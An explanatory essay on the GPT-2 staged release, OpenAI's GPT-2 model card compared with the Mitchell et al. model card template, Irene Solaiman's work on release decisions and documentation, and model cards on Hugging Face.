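# Irene Solaiman, the GPT-2 model card and documentation in AI model releases

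## Model cards and the release of GPT-2

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained machine-learning model to describe its intended uses, measured performance, limits and risks. It is part of the model's documentation, which is all the written information released with the model, including dataset descriptions and technical reports. In 2019 the AI company OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2, a language model that it released in four steps over nine months because it considered the model risky. Irene Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's report on that release, and much of her later work is about how developers should release AI models.

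Solaiman is an AI policy researcher. She was a researcher and public policy manager at OpenAI, where she started and led research on bias and social impact, according to her FWD50 conference biography, *Irene Solaiman*. She then spent almost a year building AI policy at the property company Zillow. In April 2022 she became head of global policy at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers publish and download models, and she has been its Chief Policy Officer since 2025.

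### GPT-2 and its staged release

A language model such as GPT-2 produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, collected from links on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three points from users. The model could translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for those tasks. It drew attention for its ability to continue a piece of writing. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that GPT-2 gave a reasonable continuation about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It did poorly on highly technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

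The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter it, and a developer that has published them cannot take them back.

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it warned that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and published only a much smaller version. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could build an equivalent model, but hoped that few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

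OpenAI called this approach staged release. It means publishing a model in steps, in this case from smallest to largest, with time between steps to study risks. The Innovators Under 35 award profile *Irene Solaiman* (2023) credits Solaiman with recommending it to give developers more time to test models and build in guardrails. Guardrails are measures that lower the risk of a released system, such as documentation, filters, rate limits or licences. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains why OpenAI released the models in order of size. Larger models tend to write coherent text more reliably, which also makes them more useful to bad actors. OpenAI could therefore watch how people used a small version before deciding about a larger one.

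| 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a baseline method for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report, further documentation and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and updated documentation |

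(OpenAI's earliest posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. These are the same models.)

Every step involved a release decision, a developer's choice of which parts of a system to make available, to whom and when. While the public had only the smaller versions, OpenAI gave selected research groups access to the larger ones, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface for generating text. OpenAI named four such partners in its August post. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how terrorists and extremists could use the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output. The University of Oregon developed bias probes, which are inputs designed to show whether a model tends towards certain outputs about a group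 or topic.

### The model card proposal

Model cards were very new when OpenAI wrote one for GPT-2. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) had proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference that ended two weeks before the GPT-2 announcement. The nine authors, most of whom worked at Google, wanted released models to come with a record of one or two pages, to complement the "datasheets" that other researchers had recently proposed for datasets.

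"Model Cards for Model Reporting" argued that people found out about a model's faults too late. Researchers had uncovered systematic biases in commercial systems for face detection, criminal justice and toxic comment detection, but only after the systems were in use and the people they had failed came forward. One of those people was Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who discovered that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers went on to show that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. A company choosing a model had no good way to learn about such problems in advance. Documentation, where it existed, contained very little about performance, intended uses or likely pitfalls.

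Mitchell and colleagues pointed to similar experiences in other industries. Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that show how a part performs under different test conditions. Crash testers introduced dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants had led to overdoses in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results broken down by age, race and gender.

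Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership. Developers could use a card to compare a model with its rivals, and software engineers could design products around the model's weaknesses. Organisations could decide whether to adopt the model, and policymakers could see how it might fail people. People affected by a model they had not chosen to use might draw on its card to seek a remedy. Two pages is little space to serve all these readers, and Mitchell and colleagues left the question of how well each group would understand a card to future research.

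They divided the card into nine sections, which developers could adapt to the model at hand:

1. Model details: The developer gives its name, the model's date, version and type, some basic facts about training, the licence and a contact address. The version number lets users match known bugs to the right model. Companies do not have to reveal proprietary training methods.
2. Intended use: The developer names the uses and users it had in mind. It also names out-of-scope uses, meaning those it advises against, an idea the authors took from warning labels on food and toys. A developer might warn, for example, that a text model is unsuitable for very short passages.
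3. Factors: These are the things that could change how well the model works. They include groups of people, instruments (the make of camera, say) and surroundings such as poor light. The developer lists the factors that probably matter and the ones it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists.
4. Metrics: The developer explains which measures of performance it chose and why, what score counts as a "yes", and how uncertain the figures are. The choice of measure can favour one party. The operator of a surveillance system may worry most about the people it misses, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false alarms.
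5. Evaluation data: Here the developer describes the datasets it used for testing, its reasons for choosing them and any processing it did first. The authors wanted these to include publicly available data, and difficult cases as well as typical ones.
6. Training data: Ideally the developer describes these as fully as the evaluation data. If the data are confidential, it should at least give the mix of groups in them.
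7. Quantitative analyses: This is the place for the test results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.
8. Ethical considerations: The developer discusses any sensitive data, any bearing the model could have on matters such as health or safety, and the steps it took to reduce risk. It also tries to work out who could come to harm, how probably and how badly. If it cannot tell, it should write that it considered the question and does not know.
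9. Caveats and recommendations: Anything left over goes here, such as a group missing from the test data or an experiment that somebody still needs to run.

A developer can fill in much of a model card from its own records. The quantitative analyses take more effort because someone has to collect suitable test data and run the model on it for each group.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting test results by group or condition instead of as one average. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated it with a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They tested the model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs in which annotators had labelled each face as male or female and young or old based on appearance.

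A smile detector can go wrong in two ways. It can see a smile that is not there, or it can miss one that is. Two of the rates on the sample card capture these errors:

- The false discovery rate is the share of the model's "smiling" verdicts that are wrong. If the model labels 100 faces as smiling and 10 of them are not, the rate is 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of real smiles that the model misses. If 100 people are smiling and the model labels 10 of them as not smiling, the rate is again 10%.

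The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, so the model often labeled older men as smiling when they were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed many of their smiles.

Some invented numbers show how an average can hide a result like the one for older men. Suppose the model labels 1,000 faces as smiling, and 50 of them belong to older men. It is wrong about 7 of those 50, a false discovery rate of 14%, and about 38 of the other 950, a rate of 4%. That makes 45 mistakes in 1,000, so a developer who published only the average would report a rate of 4.5%. This is less than a third of the rate for older men, because they make up only 5% of the faces labeled as smiling.

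Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show which kind of error a model makes. For example, a smile detector might be tested on two groups of 100 people, with 50 smiling in each. If it misses 10 real smiles in one group, reports 10 false ones in the other, and makes no other mistakes, it is 90% accurate for both. Which error matters more depends on the product. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that their detector might suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo collection but might be a poor choice for a diverse audience. They suggested further training on pictures of older men as a possible remedy.

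The false discovery rate was high for older men in particular, which is why the authors also asked for intersectional results, meaning results for combinations of characteristics. They gave the example of a lawsuit against General Motors that failed in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Because the court considered sex and race separately, it missed that Black women were shut out of both kinds of job.

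Mitchell and colleagues listed gaps in the sample card. CelebA had no labels for race or skin type, even though earlier research had linked skin type to unequal error rates, and it divided people into only two genders. Developers can break results down only by the labels they have. Mitchell and colleagues also noted that datasets suitable for this kind of testing were not yet common, and that it is not always clear whether anyone should label people by race or gender.

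Their second sample card described a text model from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, and compared the model's first and fifth versions. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better after the developers had worked on the bias. A card for the first version would have badly misdescribed the fifth, so the authors wanted a new card with every release.

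Testers can mark the outputs of the smile detector and the toxicity model as right or wrong. GPT-2 generates open-ended text, and most of that text has no correct answer to compare it with, so there is no obvious false negative rate to report. Mitchell and colleagues held that their framework could document any trained model and suggested, for instance, comparing a translation system's scores across demographic groups, but they did not include an example card for a model that generates open-ended text.

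### Limits the authors stated

Mitchell and colleagues meant the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits of release outweighed the foreseeable risks, not to replace that review.

They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on its writer's honesty. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. The developer picks the metrics, groups and test data, so it can leave out an awkward comparison without writing anything false, and a reader may be unable to tell. They therefore presented model cards as one transparency tool among many. Others included third-party audits, adversarial testing (in which analysts deliberately try to make a model fail) and better ways for a broad range of users to report problems.

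## What the GPT-2 model card told its readers

OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) has four of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed: model details, intended use, evaluation data, and caveats and recommendations. OpenAI used them to explain who the model was for, which uses it did not support and where the training text came from. The card has no section for factors, metrics or quantitative analyses, and it contains no test results apart from two research findings that OpenAI added in November 2019.

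### How the card developed

Earlier that year, when only the smallest GPT-2 was available, OpenAI had published a shorter set of warnings. OpenAI researcher Jeff Wu added them to the README, the introductory page of the model's code repository, in *update readme with usage caveats and calls for research*. He warned that nobody understood the model's worst-case behaviour well and that its training text contained biases and factual errors. He also recommended labelling its output as synthetic before sharing it widely, advice that the later card does not repeat. Wu described the list as "loosely inspired" by the model card proposal and suggested that other open-source projects could add similar notes.

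The earliest known version of the card dates from August 2019, the month OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model. OpenAI linked to the card from the README before releasing the largest model. The card credits Mitchell and colleagues as its inspiration but names no individual authors.

OpenAI revised the card in November 2019, when it released the full model. It changed the model's date from spring 2019 to February 2019 and added a version entry listing the sizes of all four models. It also added the two research findings, one on bias and one on detecting GPT-2's output. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted a new card with every release, but OpenAI wrote one card for the whole family of models and seems to have published it only with the third release.

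File dates in OpenAI's *gpt-2* repository suggest that the card last changed on 26 November 2019. OpenAI has since archived the repository and expects no updates. The README still contains the sentence "We are still considering release of the larger models", although OpenAI released the last of them in 2019.

### Intended and unsupported uses

OpenAI named AI researchers and practitioners as the main users. It expected researchers to study the behaviour, capabilities, biases and limits of large language models. It also listed some secondary uses it thought likely: grammar help, autocompletion for prose or code, creative writing, games and chatbots.

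The section on out-of-scope uses contains two warnings. The first is that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so OpenAI did not support uses that required the generated text to be true. In next-word prediction, a false sentence can be just as probable as a true one. The warning excludes many products, including anything that gives medical or legal advice, but people who had the weights could ignore it. Solaiman and colleagues listed a medical question-answering system among the projects that people had already built with GPT-2, though its developer presented it as a proof of concept.

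In the second warning, OpenAI advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with humans unless the deployer first studied the biases relevant to the intended use. This applied to chatbots, which OpenAI had just listed as a likely use. The card contains no test prompts, method or guidance on how much bias is acceptable, so a chatbot developer who followed the advice would have had to design the study alone.

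### The WebText data

In the card, OpenAI described WebText, GPT-2's training data, as the text of 45 million links posted by Reddit users. In February, it had given a figure of about 8 million web pages. The card does not explain the difference, which could arise because many links can lead to the same page and a developer may discard pages it cannot use.

OpenAI also wrote that it had used a blocklist to avoid subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content. It published a list of the 1,000 web domains that contributed most to WebText. The top five were Google, Archive.org, Blogspot, GitHub and the New York Times.

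A list of domains does not show what the pages contained or who shared them. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic text from language models, examined pages that appeared both in WebText and in a public imitation of it. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 of these pages on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted to special access), including at least 40,000 on r/The_Donald and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights. The 63,000 pages are less than 1% of WebText's 8 million, but that figure is a minimum because the study counted only pages found in both collections. These counts do not prove that the blocklist failed, because Reddit may have restricted some of the subreddits after OpenAI collected its data, and the card does not name the ones OpenAI blocked.

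OpenAI described WebText under "Evaluation Data" and wrote that it had both trained and evaluated GPT-2 on it. A developer can use one collection for both purposes if it keeps some of the material back for testing. Mitchell and colleagues did so with their smile detector, and their sample card lists the training and test photographs separately. The GPT-2 card does not mention any such division, which matters because a model can score well on text it has already seen without being equally good on new text. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted test data that outsiders could use, but OpenAI had released only part of WebText.

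### The bias probes

The 2019 release report describes the research behind the card's warning about bias. Solaiman and colleagues tested the two largest models for biases involving gender, race, religion and language. They chose these four partly because earlier research had often covered them, and noted that the list was far from exhaustive. They read at least 100 outputs for each prompt and sorted them into categories, which for gender were male, female and genderless.

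- **Gender:** The models mostly described "the criminal" as a man. They also made "the victim" a man slightly more often than a woman, but the crimes differed. Male victims suffered more shootings, beatings and stabbings, while female victims suffered more sexual misconduct and domestic abuse.
- **Race:** In texts that began "Police describe the suspect as", the suspect was most often white or black.
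- **Religion:** Continuations of "God is" leaned strongly towards Christianity. Others brought in philosophers such as Nietzsche, or video games, and many made no sense.
- **Language:** The researchers gave the models a sentence in Bangla that means "Every day I eat two bananas." Most of the outputs were in English or in a mixture of English and a language with a non-Latin script.

Solaiman and colleagues compared some of these patterns with US statistics. In 2017, for example, men made up 73% of arrests, and Black people made up 27% of arrests but 13% of the population. The researchers called their tests preliminary and cautioned that the result for race might change if the prompt contained a word such as "lawbreaker" instead of "suspect".

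In November OpenAI summarised this work in one sentence of the card. It had found "no statistically significant difference" between the 774-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models in its gender, race and religion probes, which implied that people should treat all versions of GPT-2 with similar caution. This does not mean that either model was free of bias, and the card does not give either model's results.

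Suppose the smaller model describes the criminal as a man in 80 of 100 outputs, and the larger model does so in 88. Both lean heavily towards men, but researchers would not normally call the difference between them significant. If the two models were equally biased, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. A test with samples of around 100 can also miss a real difference between models.

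The claim about "all versions" goes further than the evidence, since the comparison did not include the two smaller models, but this is fairly harmless because it encourages more caution. The omission of language is more important. The November edit mentions only the other three categories, although language was the one category in which Solaiman and colleagues did find a change with size. The largest model answered the Bangla prompt in Bangla or related languages more often, though much of the result was strings of characters instead of words. The card also leaves out that OpenAI had removed documents from the training data if they were less than half in English. Anyone thinking of using GPT-2 in another language would have wanted to know both facts.

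### The 95% detector

The other finding OpenAI added in November was about its detector, a separate model that tries to tell GPT-2's output from human writing. According to the card, the detector was about 95% accurate. OpenAI said that no detection method was a complete solution, and suggested combining automated detection with human judgment and metadata, such as how quickly someone produced a text.

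An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test texts were synthetic. Solaiman and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 human-written samples and 5,000 samples from GPT-2. On a real website, the synthetic share could be much lower than half.

Suppose the detector correctly classifies 95% of synthetic texts and 95% of human texts, and a website receives 10,000 texts, of which 100 are synthetic. The detector flags 95 of the synthetic texts. It wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 human texts, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

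| | Half of texts synthetic | 1% of texts synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | 5,000 | 100 |
| Human texts | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Synthetic texts flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Human texts flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 16% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but its false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are wrong) rises from 5% to 84%. At the higher rate, a teacher or moderator who read "95%" in the card and trusted each flag would mostly accuse innocent people.

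In its August update, OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need very few false positives and would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about 91% of the flags in the example would be correct. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that 95% accuracy was not high enough for the detector to work on its own. The card contains only the milder remark about a panacea.

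The example assumes that the detector makes both kinds of error equally often. The card does not show whether it does, but two prompts in the metrics section of the template cover the missing information. One is about performance measures, and for models that sort things into classes, Mitchell and colleagues recommended reporting several error rates, including the false positive rate (here the share of human texts that the detector flags) and the false negative rate (the share of synthetic texts that it misses).

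The other prompt covers decision thresholds. A detector gives each text a score, and its operator chooses the score at which a text counts as synthetic. A higher threshold flags fewer human texts but misses more synthetic ones. In *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for comparing detectors, the larger version of the GPT-2 detector flagged 2.91% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5, and the smaller version flagged 6.59%. At 0.95, these rates fell to 0.25% and 3.38%. The figures come from RAID's own collection of texts, so they cannot simply stand in for what is missing from OpenAI's card. *Who Writes What* (2025), a study of detectors and different kinds of author, reproduces them to warn that developers who do not calibrate or disclose their thresholds risk far too many false positives.

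The template's sections on factors and quantitative analyses would have required a breakdown of detection accuracy by condition, and the release report contains some of this. The main test used passages of 510 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 100 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, accuracy was only about 90%. Accuracy also depended on the sampling method, which is how a program picks each word from the model's list of likely next words. A detector trained on varied samples from the largest GPT-2 scored between about 94% and 97% on all the methods tested. Some detectors trained on a different kind of sample scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

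The detector is itself a trained model, so all these figures would naturally have gone in its own model card. OpenAI instead put the 95% figure in GPT-2's card, without error rates or test conditions.

### The missing sections

| Section in the template | GPT-2 card, November 2019 |
|---|---|
| Model details | Present |
| Intended use | Present, with out-of-scope uses |
| Factors | Missing |
| Metrics | Missing |
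| Evaluation data | Present, but describes the training data |
| Training data | No separate section |
| Quantitative analyses | Missing; two findings appear in other sections |
| Ethical considerations | No separate section; bias appears under intended use |
| Caveats and recommendations | Present |

OpenAI had a reasonable defence for some of these gaps. The template was adaptable, and its two sample cards did not cover open-ended text. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that there were no standard methods for analysing bias in such text, no established ways in which a model could be biased and "no unbiased researchers". OpenAI described its probes as qualitative and not comprehensive. It acknowledged in the card's caveats that it was hard to know which "disciplined testing procedures" would suit a model like GPT-2, and asked other researchers to investigate and share their results. Percentages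 from a few prompts might also have looked more authoritative than they were.

Still, the template has room for uncertain results. OpenAI could have listed its prompts, the number of outputs for each and the size of the possible error, along with a warning not to generalise from the results. The lack of standard methods for measuring bias also does not explain why the card has no ordinary performance scores, because researchers already had standard tests for language models in 2019 and OpenAI had run them for its technical paper. In *Add model card*, Marissa later copied ten of those scores into Hugging Face's own card for the largest GPT-2, including an accuracy of 63.24% on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

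## How Solaiman connects documentation with release decisions

Developers can use documentation as evidence when deciding whether to release a model at all, and after a release it can help people choose, use and test the model. In 2019 OpenAI produced both kinds of documentation for GPT-2, mostly in separate documents. The report that Solaiman led contains the evidence for releasing the model, while the model card contains advice for people who already had it.

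### The evidence for releasing GPT-2

OpenAI based its release decision partly on a search for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers: people with few skills or resources, programmers who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and highly skilled groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers. They monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues found only a few explicit plans for misuse and no clear cases of people sharing malicious code.

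This method works best on the least capable attackers. State-sponsored groups rarely plan in public, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by these groups. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Two of OpenAI's research partners, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, provided other evidence by measuring how credible people found news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined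 the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average credibility | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that these results made it "more inclined to release" the 1.5-billion-parameter version. It had already published the 774-million-parameter version, so it was asking how much more convincing the final model would be rather than whether GPT-2 could deceive people. That was a reasonable question by November, but a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can end up with a dangerous model after several small increases in capability.

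The averages also don't show how many stories received top scores. Of the 200 people who read a story from the largest model, 19 gave it full marks for all three qualities, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. This gap is small and could be due to chance, but the best stories matter most to a propagandist, who can generate hundreds and publish only a few. All the stories started from a single news item, so the scores may not hold for other subjects.

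Some of the evidence counted against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on writing from four extremist ideologies and found that it could produce propaganda consistent with each. Fine-tuning also made the text harder for an existing detector to catch. OpenAI published these findings and released the model anyway. Withholding it would have achieved little, since motivated groups could build their own and two researchers at Brown University had already published a similar one. OpenAI also wanted to complete the staged release as a test case for other developers.

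Solaiman and colleagues did not set a credibility score or level of misuse that would have stopped the release. They found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and called for better frameworks for doing so. The first version of their report came out in August, which gave outsiders three months to examine its reasoning before the full model was released. The last credibility scores appeared on the same day as the full model, so the public could not challenge them before the release.

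OpenAI said the model card was meant "to give people a sense of the issues inherent to language models". It omits the credibility scores and the research on extremism, so someone who read only the card would have learned about GPT-2's biases, but not why OpenAI had judged it safe enough to publish.

### From release to access

By 2023, developers were choosing among many more ways to release a model. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged these options on a scale from fully closed to fully open.

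| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Staged | More access over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, with limits on use | The original release of GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
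| Fully open | Every component, with basic documentation | BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience |

Solaiman's gradient covers the model itself, components that help people analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. She put documentation in the risk-analysis group, along with evaluation results and information about the training data and the people who helped adapt the model. A release decision therefore includes a choice about what to document publicly. A developer can publish weights with hardly any explanation, or describe a model in detail without letting anyone use it.

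A release also counts as fully open only if every component has at least basic documentation, but Solaiman set no minimum level of detail. Two fully open systems could therefore differ greatly in how well outsiders can understand them.

She also counted documentation as a guardrail. She argued that no single guardrail is enough and that guardrails work best when they are released with the system, though a developer can add them long afterward. A model can also become public earlier than planned. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. If a developer leaves the documentation until the planned release date, people may already have the model by then.

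Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguished between making a component available and making it accessible. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, but running the model locally took at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000 in total. A closed model can still be accessible. In a talk that May, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT's simple interface had opened it to people without technical skills, including a man who used it to plan the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck.

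*Beyond Release* treats comprehensive documentation as part of what makes a system accessible. To be comprehensive, documentation must be legible as well as thorough, so a long technical report can fall short if its readers cannot follow it. The paper does not offer a way to measure how comprehensive documentation is. It compares four leading models on matters such as cost, licences and supported languages, but not on their documentation.

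The 2025 paper also says that developers "rarely if ever" share how they make release decisions. It cites a 2023 transparency index, so the evidence was already somewhat dated. The GPT-2 report is a partial exception because it includes much of OpenAI's evidence and reasoning, but not who made the final decision or how they weighed the findings.

### Testing the argument

Neither paper sets out the case for documentation step by step. Taken together, they suggest an argument with four premises:

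1. Developers know things about their systems that outsiders cannot easily discover.
2. Developers cannot foresee all the effects of a system by themselves, so outsiders need this information.
3. Outsiders can make the best use of it if they receive it with the system.
4. Some developers will not provide it voluntarily, so regulation should require it for high-risk releases.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that only developers could report authoritatively on matters such as the origin of training data, costs and the work of content moderators. They examined 186 reports that developers had published at release and 248 later sources, most of them from third parties, and interviewed developers. Solaiman was one of the study's advisers, and it used seven categories of social impact from her earlier work, including bias, privacy, environmental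 costs and the labour of content moderators.

Reuel and colleagues found that third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Outsiders can test for these problems if they can query the model. They can sometimes also work out undisclosed technical facts. For example, people used a tool from the research group EleutherAI to determine the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Documentation is therefore most valuable for facts that testing can't reveal, such as OpenAI's decision to remove mostly non-English documents from GPT-2's training data.

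Solaiman also argued, plausibly, that developers need outside help because, although they probably understand a system best, few organisations have all the expertise needed to predict its effects on society. OpenAI relied on Cornell and Middlebury for some of that expertise. However, both had early access to the larger models, so their work supports sharing models with researchers at least as much as it supports publishing documents.

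Releasing documentation with the model has a clear advantage when people can download the weights, because the developer cannot make users come back later to read a warning. But some problems appear only in use, so Solaiman wanted audits both before and after deployment. Documentation published on the first day needs later updates, and people who downloaded an early copy may never see them.

In 2023, Solaiman was fairly hopeful about voluntary documentation. She wrote that the existing approaches had "proven successful", since many companies used them although nobody enforced them. But Reuel and colleagues later found that developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. In interviews, developers indicated that they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped a product win customers or comply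 with rules. Companies may run tests they do not publish, so less reporting does not necessarily mean less testing. However, unpublished results are of little use to outsiders, which strengthens the case for regulation.

Legislators have since required some documentation. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their providers a year later. Providers must document training, testing and evaluation results for regulators, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence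 Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By the time they deploy a model, developers must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions, in a model card or elsewhere. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how they review such assessments when deciding whether to deploy. This last duty comes close to the disclosure that *Beyond Release* found missing. But much of the EU documentation is not public, and neither law requires test results for different demographic groups.

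### Objections

One objection is that documentation cannot enforce anything by itself. Legal duties help, but a regulator can more easily check that a document exists than that it is complete and useful. Solaiman responds by combining documentation with other measures. She suggested that regulation could require both documentation and audits for high-risk releases, but warned that formal audits are not enough either.

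Statements about intended use, such as OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, do not bind people who have the weights. Solaiman pointed to Responsible AI Licences, which make a list of forbidden uses part of a model's legal terms. BigScience released its language model BLOOM under one of these licences, which it could enforce. According to an article on the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the licence's restrictions drew partly on the prohibited uses in BLOOM's model card.

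Licences give only partial control over how people use a model. Solaiman acknowledged that they are difficult to enforce once people can download the model, because nobody can fully monitor what people do with it. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. A licence may influence a company concerned about legal risk, but it will do little to deter an anonymous spammer.

Documentation can also help people misuse a model. Solaiman's division of components partly solves this problem, since a developer can publish information about risks while withholding the code and settings that make replication easier. She conceded that the categories overlap, and she and her colleagues noted in *Beyond Release* that the technical details scientists need to reproduce a system also help malicious actors.

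How serious this is depends on the detail. A spammer probably wouldn't benefit from learning that GPT-2 usually described criminals as men. Information about detection is more sensitive. The 2019 report revealed which method of generating text was hardest for OpenAI's detector to recognise, which could help researchers build a better detector but also help spammers avoid the existing one. OpenAI released the detector despite the same concern. A developer can reasonably withhold some details of this kind, but that does not justify leaving out intended uses, known biases or error rates.

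### Comparison with Mitchell and colleagues

Solaiman built on the model card proposal and named model cards as one successful form of documentation. She thanked Margaret Mitchell, among others, for feedback on the 2023 paper. Like Mitchell and her colleagues, Solaiman treated documentation as one tool among several, but she gave it a somewhat different purpose.

| | Mitchell and colleagues | Solaiman |
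|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To help people judge whether a model suits their needs and whom it may fail | To help people analyse and reduce the risks of a release |
| What it describes | A trained model | A whole system, including its data and development |
| Measurement | Results for relevant groups and combinations of groups | Evaluation results, with no fixed method |
| Enforcement | Depends on the writer's integrity | Regulation can require it |
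| Timing | Accompanies a model after a review of benefits and risks | Arrives at release with other guardrails |

The difference between a model and a system matters for products such as chatbots. A developer may place a content filter between the model and its users, so that the product refuses requests the model would answer. A card based on tests of the model alone could mislead readers about the product, while tests of the product alone could miss what the model does without the filter. Anyone who downloads the weights may be able to remove the filter, so they need to know how the model behaves with and without it.

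Mitchell and colleagues were much more precise about measurement because they asked for disaggregated results. Solaiman's broader approach can cover matters that such results leave out, including who moderated the training data and why the developer chose a particular form of release. But it gives readers less help in judging whether the documentation is good enough, since a developer could meet her basic condition for a fully open system and still publish only an average score.

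Mitchell and colleagues expected a review to come before the model card, and Solaiman similarly wanted companies to have internal policies setting out what they must consider before choosing how to release a system. Under both approaches, a developer should run the important tests before it makes that decision. A developer that waits until it is writing the card to break down its results by group may discover a serious problem only after it has committed to the release.

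## Model documentation at Hugging Face and whether it gets written

Hugging Face encourages developers to write model cards but lets them publish models without one. In a 2025 count, about two thirds of the models on its website, the Hub, had a card. Far fewer had information about risks or test results. Popular models tend to have fuller cards, though researchers have not established that a fuller card makes a model more popular.

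### How cards work on the Hub

Each model on the Hub has a repository, a folder that holds its weights and other files. The model card is a text file in that folder called README.md, which the Hub displays as the model's main page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a page of guidance for developers, divides the file into two parts. The top part is metadata, labelled facts that software can read, such as the model's licence and training datasets, and the rest is ordinary text for people.

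Users can search for models by licence, task or training dataset because the Hub reads these facts from the metadata. If developers name the model they adapted, the Hub links the two models. Developers can also enter test scores with a link to their source. Another field points to a newer version of the model, so visitors to an old page can see that it is out of date.

Hugging Face recommends that a model card describe the model, its intended uses and limitations (including biases), its training, the datasets used and its evaluation results. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Responsible AI in the OSS* that a model's page is blank if its repository has no README file.

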